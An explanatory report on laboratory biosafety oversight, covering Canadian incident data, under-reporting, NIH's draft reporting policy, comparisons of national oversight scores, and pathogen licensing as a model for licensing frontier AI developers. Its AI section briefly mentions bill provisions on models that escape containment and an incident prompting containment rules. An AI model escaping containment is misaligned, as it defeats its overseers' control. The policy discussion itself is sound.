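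The 71 incidents amount to 67.5 per 1,000 active licences, compared with a baseline of 55.5 for 2016 to 2023. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.099) and could be ordinary year-to-year variation. The rate has ranged from a low of 38.2 in 2022 to a high of 95.4 in 2018.

Laboratories cited human factors, meaning mistakes and cut corners, in 62 per cent of the confirmed incidents, problems with written procedures in 38 per cent, equipment in 34 per cent and training in 32 per cent. They can name several causes for one incident.

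These categories are too broad to show a laboratory what to change, but the written descriptions are more useful. In many incidents, a worker opened or examined a culture plate on an open bench instead of in a safety cabinet, without knowing that it contained a dangerous organism. Tran and colleagues therefore recommend more emphasis on using the cabinet for cultures, even where that is not common practice. Face protection was also often missing. Three quarters of the people affected were technicians or technologists, with a median of 8.5 years' experience, so most were not beginners.

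The median time from incident to report was five days, compared with 16 in 2016. A quarter of reports still took nine days or more, which is slow for a duty to report "without delay". The agency extracted the 2024 data on 10 January 2025, so incidents not reported by then are missing. Late reports change the totals. The 2023 total was 63 confirmed incidents in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) and 65 in the next annual report.

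It is harder to tell whether this reporting has made laboratories safer. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, found that written procedures fell from 34 per cent of cited causes in 2016 to 23 per cent in 2022. They suggest that investigating incidents may have prompted laboratories to improve their procedures. But in March 2018 the agency added questions to the form with specific examples of human factors, and citations of human factors rose sharply that year. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from people choosing different causes on the form.

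### What the United States and Britain publish

The American select agent programme defines a release broadly, as an event that exposes a worker or lets an agent past the laboratory's primary barriers, such as a spill outside a safety cabinet. In 2024 it received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of theft. It judged that 42 of the releases posed little or no risk of exposure. After 224 of the other releases, employers provided health services, such as monitoring or antibiotics, to 945 people, none of whom fell ill.

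Registered organisations submitted 83 of the 273 reports. The other 190 came from laboratories outside the programme, mainly ones that had found a select agent while testing a sample. These laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received health services. Canada's data point to the same hazard, which is that hospital technologists handle plates before anyone knows what is growing on them. The American programme learns of these cases only because laboratories that find a select agent by accident must report it, even though they don't have to register.

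The yearly American report gives these totals and some general examples of causes, but not how many releases came from needles, spills or faulty equipment. Laboratories can therefore learn much less from it than from the Canadian analysis, though it does allow some comparison over time. The Federal Select Agent Program (2022) counted 158 release reports in 2020, and one release led to an illness. Reports had risen by 73 per cent by 2024, but this could mean more accidents, better reporting or more testing of patients.

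Outsiders had less information before the yearly reports began with the figures for 2015. In 2017 the owner of a website that collects government documents used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the reports to Congress on thefts, losses and releases. CDC (2017) released 38 pages of records, covering the years from 2003.

Freedom-of-information requests are still the way to see individual incident reports to NIH. One batch that NIH (2022) released, posted online by the campaign group Judicial Watch, runs to 1,184 pages. A determined journalist can learn a lot from such a file, but people who live near a laboratory are unlikely to request or read one.

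In Britain, general workplace regulations require employers to notify HSE without delay if an agent likely to cause severe illness escapes or nearly escapes, and to send a report within ten days. Laboratories must also report significant accidental releases of genetically modified organisms. The public hears about the cases that end in court, such as Axminster, but these are a small and unusual share of incidents. Tran and colleagues found no foreign surveillance system similar enough for its figures to be compared with Canada's.

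### Missing definitions

A regulator can count an incident only if laboratories recognise it as one. In 2016 GAO tried to find out how often laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely before treating it as harmless, as happened in the anthrax shipments. The select agent programme initially identified 10 such failures from 2003 to 2015. GAO found 11 more and concluded that the true number was unknown. One main reason was that the programme's reporting form did not require laboratories to identify these failures. There was also no clear and consistent definition of inactivation, the process of making a pathogen harmless but still useful for research. Two laboratories could therefore have described the same kind of failure differently, or only one might have reported it.

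The draft form that NIH published with its new policy would help, because it has a box for failed inactivation. It also requires the institution to describe the cause and give a timetable for any corrections it has not yet made.

However, the draft policy creates a new problem with definitions. One trigger for reporting is an exposure at level 2 that needs treatment specific to the agent. West Nile virus has no specific treatment, so a needle prick at a university that handled the virus at level 2 would not meet this trigger, even though the lack of treatment makes the exposure more worrying. The case might fall under another trigger, a "potential laboratory-acquired infection", but the draft's general definitions omit that term. Some universities could therefore count every needle prick as a potential infection, while others might wait for a fever.

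### Why the number of reports is not the number of accidents

The relationship between reports and accidents is simple:

reported incidents = true incidents × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

Suppose a country has 100 laboratory incidents, and workers notice 60 per cent of them and report half of those they notice. The regulator receives 30 reports. If a training campaign then cuts incidents to 90 and leads workers to report 80 per cent of those they notice, the regulator receives 43 reports. The published figure has risen by more than 40 per cent even though laboratories have become safer.

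Something like this may have happened in Canada, where the agency has promoted its reporting system through webinars, courses and inspections. Tran and colleagues give greater familiarity with reporting and the return to normal work after the pandemic as possible reasons for the recent rise.

The chance that a laboratory notices an incident is well below 100 per cent. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) covers all 1,058 people affected in confirmed incidents from 2016 to 2024. Thirty-six of them became infected, and for 11 of those the laboratory did not know how. Illness or a test result was probably the first sign of these 11 incidents, and the same accident in someone who stayed healthy would have gone unreported. Infected people were also less likely than the others to have received preventive treatment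 within a week (11 per cent against 30 per cent). This may be because nobody noticed their exposure in time, but the treatment may also have prevented some infections.

Comparing two of Canada's sectors shows how much these chances matter. In 2024, government public health laboratories reported 261.9 confirmed incidents per 1,000 licences, and private firms reported 11.5. The public health laboratories' rate was about 23 times as high, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were 23 times as dangerous.

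But a licence can cover a large laboratory that tests patients' samples all day or a food company with one bench for quality control. The Canadian system does not collect workforce size or working hours, so nobody can calculate the rate per worker. Only the first three rows of the next table are real; the staff numbers and the chances of noticing and reporting an incident are invented.

| | Public health laboratories | Private firms |
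|---|---|---|
| Confirmed incidents, 2024 | 11 | 6 |
| Active licences | 42 | 523 |
| Incidents per 1,000 licences | 261.9 | 11.5 |
| Assumed staff per licence | 60 | 6 |
| Reported incidents per 1,000 staff | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Assumed chance of noticing | 80% | 60% |
| Assumed chance of reporting | 90% | 50% |
| Implied true incidents per 1,000 staff | 6.1 | 6.4 |

On these assumptions, private firms are slightly more dangerous than public health laboratories. If private firms noticed and reported incidents as reliably as public health laboratories, the firms' true rate would be 2.7 per 1,000 staff, and the public health laboratories would be more than twice as dangerous. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities, so they can't be used to rank the sectors by safety.

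The counts are also tiny. One more incident would raise the rate for public health laboratories by 24 per 1,000 licences, twice the rate for private firms. The private firms' six incidents affected 24 people, an average of four per incident, compared with two in public health laboratories. Private firms may report mainly accidents too big to overlook, or one or two incidents in crowded rooms may account for most of the 24 people.

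### How many incidents go unreported

Tran and colleagues say that they cannot estimate the scale of under-reporting in Canada. Surveys elsewhere suggest that it could be large:

- In Brazil, *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* compared workers' answers to a questionnaire with official accident records. Of 29 accidents, 13 (45 per cent) had gone unreported.
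- In Kenya, *Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya* surveyed 116 laboratory workers at 108 health facilities in 2014 and 2015. Of the 89 who had experienced an incident, 56 (63 per cent) said they had reported it. Only 25 of the 116 worked somewhere with a system for reporting exposures.
- *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* asked nurses at an infectious disease hospital about the previous 12 months. They had not formally reported 373 of 747 exposures, or half. The study cites a pooled analysis of 41 studies and 19,635 healthcare workers, in which about 60 per cent of workers had under-reported.

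None of these surveys covers research laboratories like those in Canada, and the Brazilian and Kenyan ones included falls and other accidents that involved no pathogen. The surveys also could not count exposures that workers didn't notice or had forgotten. If Canadian workers reported at the same rate as the nurses, the 71 confirmed incidents would imply a total of about 142 noticed incidents. This figure is only illustrative, because Canadian laboratories have a legal duty to report and the agency inspects them.

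### Protecting the person who reports

The nurse survey also found that under-reporting was associated with the hospital's safety climate, nurses' sense of job security, and psychological safety, roughly the belief that speaking up will not be held against you. Nurses who knew how to report were less likely to under-report, but recent biosafety training was not independently associated with under-reporting. The survey covered one hospital at one time, so it cannot show that reassuring staff would increase reporting, but it suggests that another training course would not be enough.

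American safety managers who met with NIH also thought that anonymous reporting would encourage people to come forward without fear of punishment, according to a summary of the meeting (NIH, 2026). Laboratories have some reason for that fear, since HSE prosecuted the Pirbright Institute over breaches that the institute had reported itself.

Confidentiality alone does not guarantee reports. The public can report concerns about select agents through confidential systems run by two inspectors general, and since 2015 these have received no more than five reports a year. By contrast, the confidential system that NASA has run for the American aviation regulator since 1976 has collected well over a million reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation that caused no accident. The select agent systems are mainly a way to raise concerns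 about a laboratory, while the aviation system invites people to describe their own mistakes and can spare them a penalty. The number of reports does not prove that the aviation system made flying safer, but it does show that people will report their errors on these terms.

The draft NIH policy borrows part of this model. It would create a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center, separate from NIH's grant offices, to which institutions could send voluntary reports of near misses. The center would remove identifying details, and NIH could not use the reports to punish an institution or cut its funding. This protection has two gaps:

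- It would not apply if the incident led to an infection or a release into the environment. A university that reports a near miss on Monday could lose its protection if the worker falls ill on Friday.
- It would protect the institution from NIH but would not protect a technician from the institution. The nurse survey suggests that fear for one's own job matters, and the draft leaves that to each employer.

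Regulators can also penalise a laboratory more heavily for failing to report an accident than for the accident. Canada's new civil penalties are mainly for failing to notify the agency, so they will give laboratories a reason to report even embarrassing mistakes.

### Publication, candour and security

Under the draft, universities would have to post all their incident reports online for at least five years, along with NIH's final response to each report it receives. NIH would also publish a yearly summary. Posting incident reports would make a bigger difference to the public than posting committee minutes, which mainly record plans rather than what went wrong. A neighbour could check whether the local university had dealt with an accident, and other laboratories could read about its cause.

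Publishing reports could also make them rarer and vaguer. The draft form requires the name of the scientist in charge and the job titles of the people involved, but not their names. In a laboratory with one graduate student, the job title identifies the student. Someone who expects colleagues to read about a mistake online may not report a small cut, or a safety officer may describe it as vaguely as possible.

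The danger is greatest for minor incidents. Serious ones are harder to hide because people need treatment, equipment needs repair and other staff know about them. A mouse bite in a level 1 laboratory is easy to keep quiet, and the public gains little from reading about it. But the draft would require universities to post reports of such bites, even though NIH would not receive them. ABSA International had asked NIH to base its reporting criteria on risk and leave minimal-risk exposures to institutions. The draft mostly does this for reports to NIH but not for publication.

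A better balance might be to post full reports of serious incidents and publish only an anonymous yearly analysis of the rest. Canada publishes only this kind of analysis for all its incidents. This approach would still show other laboratories which accidents are common, but the university would decide which incidents counted as minor, and outsiders could not check its decisions.

Some laboratories already publish incident reports voluntarily. According to Houston Landing's *Galveston biolabs disclose mishaps that potentially exposed workers to infectious diseases*, the University of Texas Medical Branch has for many years posted short accounts of possible exposures in its laboratories, which include two level 4 facilities. Its latest update added three incidents from 2024 to 66 others going back to 2002. Publication evidently doesn't stop a university from recording accidents, but the list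 leaves out incidents that university officials decided posed no potential exposure, and any that staff never reported.

Security is a weaker reason to withhold accident reports than stock lists, because a report that a worker cut a finger is of little use to a thief. Reports of missing vials or broken locks could be useful to one, and the draft would cover inventory and security problems that may affect public health. To reduce this risk, it bans building names and room numbers and otherwise applies much the same redaction rules as for committee minutes.

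If NIH adopts the rule, it will not be able to tell from the number of reports whether publicity has made people less candid. The policy would also extend to unmodified pathogens and change what triggers a report, so the total could rise even if scientists became less candid. NIH could get a better answer by separately counting the incidents that both the old and new rules cover, such as potential exposures to genetically modified agents at biosafety level 3, and by surveying laboratory workers anonymously before and after the change.

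## Measuring whether national oversight works

A rise in incident reports can mean more accidents or better reporting. Partly for that reason, people comparing countries' oversight have mostly compared their written rules and policies, which are easier to observe.

### Rules, practice and outcomes

Suppose a country requires technicians to open cultures of dangerous bacteria inside a safety cabinet. A researcher can check whether the rule exists, whether technicians follow it, and whether fewer of them fall ill.

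A small team can check the written rules of many countries, because most laws are public. This can reveal serious gaps, since inspectors cannot enforce a law that doesn't exist, but it cannot show whether people follow the rules. Canada does best in both of the main comparisons of written rules, yet many of its exposure incidents in 2024 began with someone opening a culture plate on an open bench.

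What people do in the laboratory is a closer measure of safety. Inspections, audits and staff surveys can all show this, although people may behave better while an inspector is watching. Results are also hard to compare between countries. Canadian inspectors found about six shortcomings per licence in 2018–19, but a regulator with a shorter checklist would have found fewer in the same laboratories.

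The public cares about outcomes such as infections and escapes, but these are rare and under-reported. They also depend on how much dangerous work a country does, so a country could halve its laboratory infections by halving its research.

### GAO's comparison of ten G20 members

In February 2026 GAO compared the written rules of ten G20 members with those of the United States. Its analysts drew ten components, such as risk assessment, staff training and inventory management, from the advisory biosafety manual that CDC and NIH publish. Eight experts commented on the list, which led only to small wording changes. The analysts then collected each member's public laws, regulations, policies and guidelines, with help from the Law Library of Congress and most of the governments.

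Each component has one to three parts. An analyst rated a part "comparable" if a country's documents contained all or nearly all of its elements, in the same words or technically equivalent ones, and "somewhat comparable" if they contained at least one. A second analyst reviewed the ratings. Each component received the rating that most of its parts had, so a country that lacks one part out of three can still get the top rating. Britain's institutional policies, for example, were rated somewhat comparable because British documents describe how an institution should organise its oversight but not how it should protect sensitive information.

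Canada was comparable on all ten components and the European Union on nine. China, India, Mexico and Britain were each comparable on seven, Australia and South Africa on four, the African Union on one and Japan on none. Biosecurity was the weakest area, since only Canada's documents fully matched the American biosecurity component.

GAO also compared other countries' oversight with the extra precautions that the United States requires for select agents and for research that others could misuse. Canada matched seven of the nine US components, and Australia and China matched six each. Part of this standard is out of date because it came from the 2012 and 2014 policies that the US government replaced in July.

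GAO did not assess whether any member implements or enforces its rules, and it warns readers not to treat a difference from American practice as a weakness. For instance, GAO rated Britain "not comparable" on inventory management, but British regulators have not found that strict inventories reduce biosafety risks, so the rating reflects a disagreement between regulators as much as a gap in oversight.

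The analysts also did not separate requirements from recommendations. A country could therefore match the American manual with a voluntary one, and Canada's binding standard would earn no more credit. This is the study's most serious limitation for comparing licensing laws with voluntary guidance.

A few ratings may be incomplete. Chinese officials reported revisions to two documents too late for the analysts to include them. South Africa did not answer a request to check the list of documents. The State Department later advised that sending South Africa the finished analysis would conflict with American policy towards the country, so South African officials never commented on the ratings.

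### The Global BioLabs scorecards

King's College London's Global BioLabs project used a stricter standard, giving countries points for laws, regulations and other statutory measures but none for guidance. In 2023 it scored the 27 countries that had or planned a level 4 laboratory. The 41 items add up to 48 points: 20 for biosafety, 18 for biosecurity and 10 for oversight of research that others could misuse. Canada came top with 46 points, followed by the United States with 42, and Saudi Arabia came last with three. No later edition appears to have followed.

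The researchers chose the items by comparing six existing frameworks, including ISO 35001 and WHO's evaluation tool. A law on research that others could misuse is worth four points, a national association of biosafety professionals is worth two, and a duty to report biosafety incidents is worth one. Giving an association twice the weight of compulsory incident reporting is hard to justify if the aim is to measure safety.

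Canada's score for misuse shows another weakness of counting laws. Canada was the only country to receive all seven points available for having a law and a national oversight body. Yet its regulator may never hear of an experiment that makes a virus more transmissible, because the scientist normally has to report it only inside the institution.

The table sets the biosafety scores beside GAO's results for the seven individual countries that appear in both studies.

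| Country | GAO: components comparable (of 10) | King's College London: biosafety points (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 20 |
| China | 7 | 18 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 18 |
| India | 7 | 5 |
| Australia | 4 | 20 |
| South Africa | 4 | 16 |
| Japan | 0 | 19 |

The GAO and King's College London scores are almost unrelated (the correlation is about −0.15, though seven countries are too few to say much). Japan is last in GAO's scores and nearly top in King's College London's, while India shows the reverse pattern. This is probably because the two studies counted different things. GAO accepted guidance, but for this part of its study it considered only documents that cover most or all biological agents, and the Japanese documents it found deal with genetically modified organisms or especially dangerous agents. King's College London accepted narrower rules, but only statutory ones. India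 probably has broad guidance with less legal backing.

Both choices are reasonable, but each score mostly reflects the choice of which documents to read rather than how safe Japanese laboratories are.

To gauge whether countries could carry out their rules, King's College London also combined seven existing indexes, covering subjects such as corruption, political stability and terrorism, into a general governance rating for each country. The ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the laboratory scores, so well-run countries tend to have more laboratory rules. They may also enforce them better, but the correlation doesn't show whether they do.

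### The Global Health Security Index and WHO's evaluations

The Global Health Security Index covers what a country needs to prevent and handle outbreaks, from vaccination to hospital beds. Its main sponsor is the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit focused on nuclear and biological threats. NTI and its partners published global editions in 2019 and 2021. The newest edition, from July 2026, covers only the 54 African countries.

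According to the GHS Index's *Methodology* (2026), researchers use public sources to answer 190 mostly yes-or-no questions about each country. The researchers do not interview officials, which spares governments work and lets anyone repeat the assessment. But a country that keeps its security rules secret can score as though it had none.

The index places biosafety, biosecurity and research that others could misuse in its "prevention" category. The biosafety questions ask whether a country has legislation, an agency to enforce it and standard training for staff. The biosecurity questions add items such as secure storage, transport rules and personnel checks. These questions are again mostly about rules, though the training items come a little closer to practice.

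The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa's Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026) reports that African countries scored an average of 18.2 out of 100 for biosafety, 14.9 for biosecurity and 1.9 for oversight of research that others could misuse. The scores are rising. The GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) counts 12 countries with an agency responsible for biosafety rules, up from one in 2021. Eight of the 54 countries keep track of where their dangerous pathogens are, and measures based on documents are good at finding this sort of gap.

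South Africa's biosecurity score on the index rose from 6 to 54 in five years. At about the same time, GAO found no South African text that matched its biosecurity component. Both could be right, because the index gives credit for national measures such as transport regulations, while GAO looked for rules requiring each institution to run a security programme.

For the 2019 edition of the index, a panel of 21 experts decided how much each category should count. They gave less weight to health systems and the general risk environment, which then mattered a great deal during COVID-19. Since 2021 the index has weighted all six categories equally, on the principle that they should count the same if nobody knows which matter most. Users can download the data and set their own weights.

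Equal weights are an honest choice when the right weights are unknown, but they still determine how much each topic counts. The prevention category makes up a sixth of the total and contains seven indicators. If those indicators also count equally, biosafety is worth 1/42 of the overall score, or 2.4 per cent. Biosafety, biosecurity and misuse together are worth about 7 per cent, so a country could score zero on all three and still reach 93 out of 100.

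WHO's Joint External Evaluations come closest to examining practice. A government volunteers, assesses itself, and then receives a team of outside experts, who discuss the evidence with officials and visit some facilities. The team scores each capacity from 1 (none) to 5 (sustainable). WHO does not combine the scores into one total, so it does not have to weight them. Two of the scores cover biosafety and biosecurity, one for the national system and one for training and practices.

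When 39 of these reports had been published, NTI found that 74 per cent of the countries had limited or no capacity for a national biosafety and biosecurity system, and 64 per cent had limited or no capacity for training. WHO has since revised the evaluation tool, now in its third edition, so newer scores may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones. The visiting experts can ask awkward questions that a web search could not answer. But the host government helps to choose what they see, and they have little time for laboratories because a visit covers the whole health system in about a week.

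### What COVID-19 revealed about the scores

The Covid-19 pandemic was an unplanned test of the Global Health Security Index. The United States and Britain, ranked first and second in 2019, both reported very high numbers of deaths. Several early studies found that the index did not predict how countries fared. Haider and colleagues (*Epidemiology & Infection*, 2020) found no useful relationship between countries' outcomes and either the index or WHO's evaluation scores.

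These comparisons were biased against the index in two ways. Countries with good surveillance count more of their COVID-19 deaths, so they look worse. Rich countries also have older populations, and the virus was far more dangerous to older people.

Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct both problems in a 2023 paper in *BMJ Global Health*. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, instead of reported COVID-19 deaths. To adjust for age, they calculated how many people would have died in each country if every age group had faced the death rates of a reference country, and divided the country's excess deaths by that number. For example, if an old country would have had 100 deaths at the reference rates and had 80, its ratio is 0.8. If a young country of the same size would have had 10 and had 20, its ratio is 2, even though the old country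 lost four times as many people.

After these corrections, and after allowing for income, countries with higher index scores had lower death ratios. The GHS Index's makers now similarly claim that most countries that entered the pandemic with strong capacities had lower mortality. But the paper's result held with one set of excess-death estimates and not with those of WHO or *The Economist*, and some of its authors had helped to build the index. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* covering 177 countries also adjusted for factors such as age, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people predicted infection rates better. The index's makers warn that it is not "a predictive measure".

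On a favourable reading, the index probably measures something real about health systems, but politics and trust can easily outweigh it. Even a perfect correlation with COVID-19 deaths would be almost no evidence about laboratories, because laboratory oversight is a small part of the score and good safety cabinets do not protect the public from a virus that travellers bring into the country.

A proper test would compare countries' biosafety scores with their rates of laboratory infection. Nobody can do this yet, because Canada is the only country with suitable national figures. If others began to publish, the first results would probably mislead, as the early COVID-19 studies did, because the countries with the best oversight would also have the best reporting and so would seem to have the most accidents.

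### Why laboratory infections are too rare to compare

Suppose that the reporting problem disappeared and every country counted its laboratory infections perfectly. There would still be too few of them.

The yearly figures in Tran and colleagues add up to 14 incidents with a confirmed laboratory-acquired infection from 2016 to 2024. (Another 19 involved a suspected one, which probably explains most of the difference from the 36 infected people in the longer-term Canadian study.) Over the same nine years, the numbers of active licences add up to 8,904 licence-years, where one licence-year is one licence held for one year. The rate is therefore

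14 / 8,904 ≈ 0.0016, or about 1.6 infections per 1,000 licence-years.

This figure is based on only 14 events, so chance alone could change it substantially. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.6 per 1,000, which means that even nine years of the best national data available cannot distinguish a regime from one nearly three times as dangerous.

Now imagine two countries, one with a true rate of 2 per 1,000 and the other with half that. How much data would each need for a statistician to notice the difference? If infections occur independently at a steady rate, the standard approximation is

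n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

Here n is the number of licence-years needed in each country, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the two true rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). The top of the fraction reflects random variation, and the bottom is the square of the difference in rates, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the data needed. With these rates,

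n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.002 + 0.001) / (0.001)² ≈ 23,500.

Canada has about 1,050 licences, so collecting this much data would take about 22 years, and the other country would have to do the same. Regulations, technology and the pathogens under study would all change in the meantime.

That calculation assumes that one regime is twice as good as the other, but real reforms rarely achieve that much. The next table shows the calculation for a smaller improvement, and also for exposure incidents, which are far more common than infections.

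| Event | Rates compared, per 1,000 licence-years | Licence-years needed in each group | Years of Canadian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 2 and 1 | 23,500 | 22 |
| Infection | 2 and 1.5 | 110,000 | 104 |
| Exposure incident | 60 and 30 | 785 | Under 1 |
| Exposure incident | 60 and 45 | 3,700 | 3.5 |

The figures for exposures are too optimistic. The variance of Canada's yearly exposure rate is about six times what it would be if incidents occurred at a steady rate, so detecting a halving would take closer to five years than nine months. Exposure counts also depend on people's willingness to report. Infections are harder to hide, but they are too rare to compare.

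Statistics are even less useful for escapes that start outbreaks. If no event occurs in n years of operation, the highest annual rate still plausible at the 95 per cent level is about 3/n. King's College London counted 51 level 4 laboratories in operation at the start of 2023. If all of them ran for ten years without such an escape, that would be weak evidence of safety. The record would cover 510 laboratory-years and would still be consistent with a rate of 3 in 510, which is about one escape every three years across the 51 laboratories.

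The same arithmetic applies to Britain's change of regulator in 2008. The change was a useful natural experiment, but the record of escapes could not show whether the new arrangement worked.

### What regulators could measure instead

Regulators could count frequent events that plausibly lead to harm. None of the measures below is as convincing as a fall in infections, but each could indicate within a few years whether oversight is working.

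For 2024, Tran and colleagues list 54 confirmed reports of near misses, meaning incidents that exposed nobody. These reports are better used for learning than for scoring laboratories, because a regulator that judged laboratories by their number of near misses would soon receive fewer reports. The regulator could instead track the share of reports that identify a cause and lead to a correction, which should rise if laboratories are learning.

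**Audit findings.** Audits of randomly chosen laboratories measure practice without relying on reports. They also need much less data. If 20 per cent of laboratories under one regime and 10 per cent under another had a serious fault, detecting the difference with the same confidence and power would take about 200 audits in each country instead of 23,500 licence-years. Both countries would have to use the same checklist, and ideally mixed teams of inspectors, so that differences in inspection were not mistaken for differences in laboratory practice.

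Serious faults are only an indirect measure of infections, and some items on a checklist may have nothing to do with safety. A regulator could test each item by checking whether laboratories with that fault later report more exposures in comparable work, then drop the items that don't predict exposures.

American select agent rules already require yearly drills. An outside team could give many laboratories the same drill and record how long each takes to tell the regulator that a vial is missing, whether staff can find a tube picked at random from the inventory, and whether the biosafety committee notices that a fictional protocol proposes too low a containment level. Few other measures test the committee's reviewers. Because people know they are in a drill, the results measure their ability better than their habits.

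A regulator could anonymously survey laboratory workers with the questions from the nurse survey and use the answers to correct its official count. Workers who answer may differ from those who don't, so comparing repeats of the same survey within one country is more reliable than comparing countries.

**Staggered introduction.** These measures can show that laboratories improved after a new rule, but not that the rule caused the improvement. A government could test this by introducing the rule in stages and choosing by lottery which institutions go first. Comparing those institutions with the ones still waiting would show the rule's effect. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors relied on a similar comparison.

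NIH's draft biosafety policy would apply to every funded institution six months after publication. To test whether it works, NIH could instead use a lottery to bring in a third of the institutions at six months, a third at 18 and the rest at 30. Some laboratories would then wait longer for a protection that NIH believes in, but this drawback would be modest if the highest-risk laboratories all went first and the lottery covered only the rest. Outcomes would have to be measured through audits or surveys, because the new policy changes what institutions must report.

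Canada could run a similar trial on inspection, because it cannot visit all its risk group 2 laboratories. It could choose laboratories at random for an extra visit and, two years later, audit 200 that had the visit and 200 that did not. At the agency's 2018–19 pace, those 400 audits would take about five years' worth of inspections, so it would need extra inspectors or outside help. Canada would then know whether its inspections make laboratories safer to work in, or at least reduce serious faults.

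## Pathogen licensing as a model for licensing AI developers

Most licences control what a company sells or uses. Pathogen licences also cover the research that comes first, so people who want governments to license AI developers often cite them. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training these models on huge amounts of text and other data produces a file of numbers called weights, which anyone with enough computing power can run.

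The proposal would require a permit to train, hold or release such a model. Keeping a stolen copy of the weights would therefore be an offence, much as keeping a pathogen without a licence is in Canada.

### Proposals and bills since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework that included a licensing regime. By then Markus Anderljung and colleagues had discussed licences for developing frontier models and named the US select agent programme as a rare precedent.

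Congress has since moved towards weaker designs. A 2025 bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would make developers put their largest models through Energy Department tests before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The main AI safety bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license the evaluators who check developers, but not the developers themselves. Large developers would have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and the very largest would also have to hire a licensed evaluator.

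Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, circulated its own draft bill in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would need no licence. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

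Critics expect unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits, roughly as pollution auditors in Gujarat did. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, also objects that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from allowing it. But Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

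None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). People interviewed for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) thought that only a Senate bill then in preparation had a chance before 2027. As of early December, no bill to license AI developers appears to have reached a vote in either chamber.

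### What *Catching bugs* found

In December 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Catching bugs*, by Anderson-Samways and Acharya, which examines what the select agent programme could teach AI regulators. Its main finding in favour of licensing is that a government can regulate research before any product exists. From 2014 to 2021, CDC received 113 requests for experiments that might need special approval. Only 20 did, and CDC refused eight. *Catching bugs* concludes that developers of the riskiest AI models, but not other developers, should also need a licence at the research stage, because someone could steal a model before its release and a model might even cause harm during training.

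The case for licensing research is a little weaker for AI than for pathogens. A select agent is dangerous from the day it arrives at the laboratory, whereas a model that has barely begun training can do almost nothing. The danger builds up during training, so a licence at the start is useful mainly because it puts the rules in place before they are needed.

The findings on inspectors' expertise are mixed. Most select agent inspectors have advanced degrees in relevant subjects, and most laboratory staff whom GAO interviewed thought the inspectors knew enough. But a former inspector said some colleagues came straight from university and started work after five days of training. Another said people who join CDC lose touch with hands-on research. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think a federal AI inspectorate could work if it kept training its staff and had outsiders check their work. They also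 expect recruitment to be harder, because AI companies pay so much more than the government.

The programme was worst at anticipating new risks. Congress expanded it only after the attacks of 2001, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya suspect that strict AI rules will also come only after a disaster or a near miss. There are already signs of this. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

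In 2010, a National Research Council committee studied whether regulators could replace the select agent list with predictions of how dangerous an organism is, based on its genome. It concluded that such predictions would not be certain enough for regulation for decades, and suggested flagging worrying genetic sequences instead. Anderson-Samways and Acharya propose a similar approach for AI, a database of early warning signs such as an unusually large training run or unusual training data. Where even these signs are unreliable, they would consider slowing or pausing development.

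Their evidence for these recommendations is limited. They interviewed three people, all former CDC officials, and acknowledge that some of their lessons for AI come from general arguments about regulation rather than from the programme's record.

### The parts of a pathogen regime and their AI counterparts

The table matches each part of a pathogen regime with its closest AI equivalent. The last column is based on the bill and on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors.

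| Pathogen regime | AI counterpart | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A model, in practice its weights | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Risk group | The model's dangerous abilities, or the computing power used to train it | Duties rise with the developer's revenue and spending |
| Containment level | Security around the weights, and limits on what a model can reach during tests | Developer writes its own plan, subject to federal minimum requirements |
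| Staff vetting | Background checks on people who can copy the weights | Not in the summary |
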